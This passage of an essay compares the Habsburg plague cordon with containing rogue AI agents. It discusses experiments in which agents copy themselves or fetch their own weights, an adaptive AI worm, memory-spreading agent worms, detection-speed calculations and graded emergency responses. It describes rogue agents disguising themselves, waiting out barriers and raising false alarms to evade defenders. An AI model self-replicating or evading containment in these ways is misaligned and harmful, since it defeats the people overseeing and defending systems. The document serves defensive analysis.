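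The Marathon Initiative presented the Habsburg cordon as a lesson for the coronavirus pandemic. Nobody seems to have applied it to AI, so critics have not yet tested the comparison made here.

| What helped the cordon | On the Habsburg border | With rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few crossing points | Eighteen stations and a guarded line | Partly: possible for an organisation, but not for a country |
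| A time limit on hidden infection | About a week in people | No |
| A clean interior | Probably no plague reservoir left by the 1720s | Mostly no |
| A cooperative neighbour | Ottoman governors usually tolerated the controls | Partly: other governments might help |
| Time to respond | Days or weeks | No, unless the response is automatic |
| People willing to bear the cost | Border soldiers, who had little choice | Partly |

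A country has too many electronic crossing points to guard. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, besides satellites and private links. A national border would also be the wrong place for a cordon, since rogue agents could be running on hijacked computers on both sides. A cordon around each hospital or power company would make more sense, because each can cut its outside connections to a handful. Guan and colleagues recommend wider use of this kind of isolation, but it would mean thousands of small cordons, some of them badly run.

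Waiting for signs of infection would not work with rogue AI. A person with plague fell ill within about a week, but a program can sit idle on a machine for a year. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. In this respect rogue AI is more like cholera, whose carriers often looked healthy. Cleaning is a better option for computers than it was for travellers, because a technician can erase the machine and reinstall everything from a trusted copy, provided that copy is sound.

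The interior is not clean either, because anyone can download capable AI models. In a few of the successful runs by Air and colleagues, the agent fetched the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine. Even if defenders deleted every running copy, somebody could start the population again from a download. The Habsburgs would have faced a similar problem if wild rodents in Hungary had carried plague. Companies also routinely run AI models and move large files, so a rogue copy can look like normal work. A power company could still keep AI models out of the system that controls its turbines, so that at least that system would start clean.

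The Ottoman governors had reasons to cooperate, since their own towns suffered from plague and they wanted the customs revenue from trade. Governments today share a similar interest in stopping rogue agents, but have less reason to trust each other about where an attack began. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior American officials faced a global cyberattack by rogue agents, and a key need was to work out who was responsible before shaping an international response. A government might also shelter rogue agents that it found useful. The comparison might slightly favour AI in one respect, since nobody could bargain with plague, but rogue agents might be deterred or persuaded. Vermeer does not examine deterrence or persuasion but thinks they would probably be critical parts of a strategy.

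Response time is a much bigger problem. Deaths in Irig doubled about every five days, and officials in Vukovar acted two or three weeks late and still saved the town. Air and colleagues found that an agent needed thirty to sixty minutes to make each copy. They contrast this with a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, which found that companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. In ten days, one agent working at an hour per copy could make 240 copies, even if none of those copies replicated.

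Software could do most of the guarding and, unlike the Habsburg border guards, would not have to go home for the harvest. But Guan and colleagues point out that attackers using stolen computers pay nothing for each new victim, while defenders have to pay to protect every machine. People already accept considerable losses from cybercrime. Sourbut writes that it costs trillions of dollars a year and that the damage is still largely manageable. A harder problem is the small firm that skimps on security because most of the harm would fall on others. The Habsburgs dealt with a similar problem by making border families serve, but few governments could force businesses to do the same now.

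### An intruder that can study the guards

The most important difference is that a capable AI agent could plan its way past a barrier, and plague could not. An agent could wait for a better moment, disguise itself as something harmless, and learn from a failed attempt, whereas failing to cross at Zemun did not make plague any better at crossing at Brod. The worm in the experiment by Guan and colleagues examined each machine before choosing an attack, and tried something else if the attack failed. By reading published warnings, it also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. Defenders can stop an ordinary worm by repairing the few flaws it uses, but each repair closed only one of this worm's routes.

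Copying makes the problem worse, because a small program can copy itself in seconds and the copies can share whatever one of them discovers. Many computers also run the same software, so a single flaw can expose thousands of them at once. On the Habsburg border, a guard who fell asleep near Kostajnica did not disable the other posts. Ortutay recalls that in 2024 one faulty update from a security company accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world.

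Smugglers are a better historical comparison for rogue AI than plague is, because they knew the guards' habits. The cordon could tolerate them because most carried tobacco or salt, and hardly any were infected. A rogue AI population would be more like smugglers who all carried plague and were trying to spread it. The low number of plague outbreaks in the Habsburg lands is very weak evidence of how well the cordon would have stopped such smugglers.

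### When a leaky line is enough

A defence can work without stopping every intruder. Plague sometimes crossed the Habsburg cordon, but officials usually contained it. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, give a mathematical reason to think that a similar defence could work against rogue AI.

In the model, a group of N agents works together to take over more computers. In each period they make one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). If it succeeds, the group gains κ new agents for each one it already has. Defenders or other causes remove a share μ of the agents in the same period. The group therefore grows on average only if κ × p(N) is greater than μ, which means p(N) must exceed μ/κ.

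If the agents worked separately, the chance of success would not depend on their number, so either every group would grow or every group would shrink. But if larger groups are better at breaking in, there is a critical size below which a group dies out and above which it keeps growing.

In one of the paper's examples, a group of sixteen agents succeeds 10 per cent of the time but must succeed 20 per cent to grow. The paper sets the benefit of teamwork at 0.035, so doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent. The critical size is then 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents.

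Under the same formula, if the defenders removed agents twice as fast, the group would need a 40 per cent success rate to grow, and the critical size would rise to about 1.7 million. If the agents improved instead, so that a group of sixteen succeeded 15 per cent of the time, the critical size would fall to about ninety. These inputs are invented and the results are extremely sensitive to them, so only the direction of each change means much. Crawley and Tanaka offer the model as a framework for discussion rather than a forecast.

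The lesson for a hospital would be to find intruders quickly and keep its networks divided, so that a few agents in one part cannot join up with others. It could then stay safe even if some agents got in and the population outside never went away. But it would have to keep up with the agents' abilities, because a defence that was good enough last year might be on the wrong side of the threshold after the next generation of models.

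### The breach calculation with a faster intruder

For plague, the earlier estimate assumed five breaches a century, with nine out of ten contained. The version below is only an illustration of how speed changes the result, not a forecast.

Suppose defenders can contain an outbreak if they notice it before it reaches 100 victims, whether people or computers. Growing from one victim to 100 takes about 6.6 doublings. Suppose also that the chance of discovery is the same in every hour until somebody notices. If the outbreak doubles every d days and the median time to notice it is m days, the chance of noticing too late is 2^(−6.6 × d/m).

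With Irig's doubling time of five days and a median of ten days to notice, the outbreak would take thirty-three days to reach 100 victims, and the chance of noticing too late would be about 10 per cent, as assumed earlier. The AI worm that Guan and colleagues built grew from one machine to about twenty-one in a week, doubling every 1.6 days on average. Doubling every hour is close to the worst case in the experiments by Air and colleagues. It would require every attempt to succeed and a steady supply of vulnerable machines.

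The last two columns show the chance of going ten years without a widespread outbreak, first at the old breach rate and then at 100 times that rate.

| Doubling time | Median time to notice | Breaches contained | Clear decade at 5 breaches a century | Clear decade at 5 breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days (plague in Irig) | 10 days | 90% | 95% | 0.7% |
| 1.6 days (test worm) | 10 days | 52% | 79% | Almost none |
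| 1 hour | 10 days | 2% | 61% | Almost none |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 90% | 95% | 0.7% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 99% | 99.5% | 61% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 99.99% | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |

The containment rate depends only on how quickly defenders notice an intruder relative to how quickly it spreads. With a ten-day delay, an intruder that doubles every hour would escape almost every time. Automatic systems that usually detected intruders within half an hour could do better than the Habsburgs ever did, even with a hundred times as many breaches.

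That result is too optimistic for two reasons. An intruder that hides, or spreads slowly to avoid attention, could take much longer to notice. And if a shared flaw let in 100 copies at once, the outbreak would be too big to contain from the start, even if it were detected quickly.

### Alerts and trade

The Habsburgs lengthened quarantine when their informants reported plague nearby, and AI researchers have proposed similarly graded warnings and responses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes warning levels that run from isolated incidents to a fundamental failure of control at Level 5. Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes of increasing severity: isolating particular systems, dividing or shutting down networks, and cutting off critical infrastructure such as power. But Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident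 should trigger an emergency response.

Speed matters here too. For incidents with no hostile AI behind them, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt a stock market. Against a hostile AI, the framework relies on deliberate steps that somebody has to authorise. That is sensible for shutting down a power grid, but those steps could take far longer than an hour. A hospital's security system could disconnect a suspect machine at once and leave the bigger decisions to people, much as the station directors acted before Vienna's orders arrived.

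False alarms would be a problem, as they were at Mehadia. Rogue agents might invent threats, as some merchants did, to cause a closure that would hurt somebody else. They might also raise so many alarms that people stopped paying attention.

The most useful example from the cordon may be how it handled trade. Shutting down the internet would be like closing the whole border, and Vermeer expects a shutdown to cause massive economic harm. A hospital could instead copy the no-contact *Rastelle* by accepting test results from outside in a fixed format and refusing programs or free text.

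Some evidence suggests that blocking one step can be enough to stop an AI worm from spreading. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments with worms that spread through the messages and memories of AI agents. One worm, Morris-II, could spread only if the system stored incoming text, retrieved it later and reused it in its own output. Another, AgentWorm, stopped spreading when researchers confined the agents so they could not change their own permanent settings.

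The defenders would still have to judge correctly what was safe to let in, as Habsburg officials failed to do with grain.
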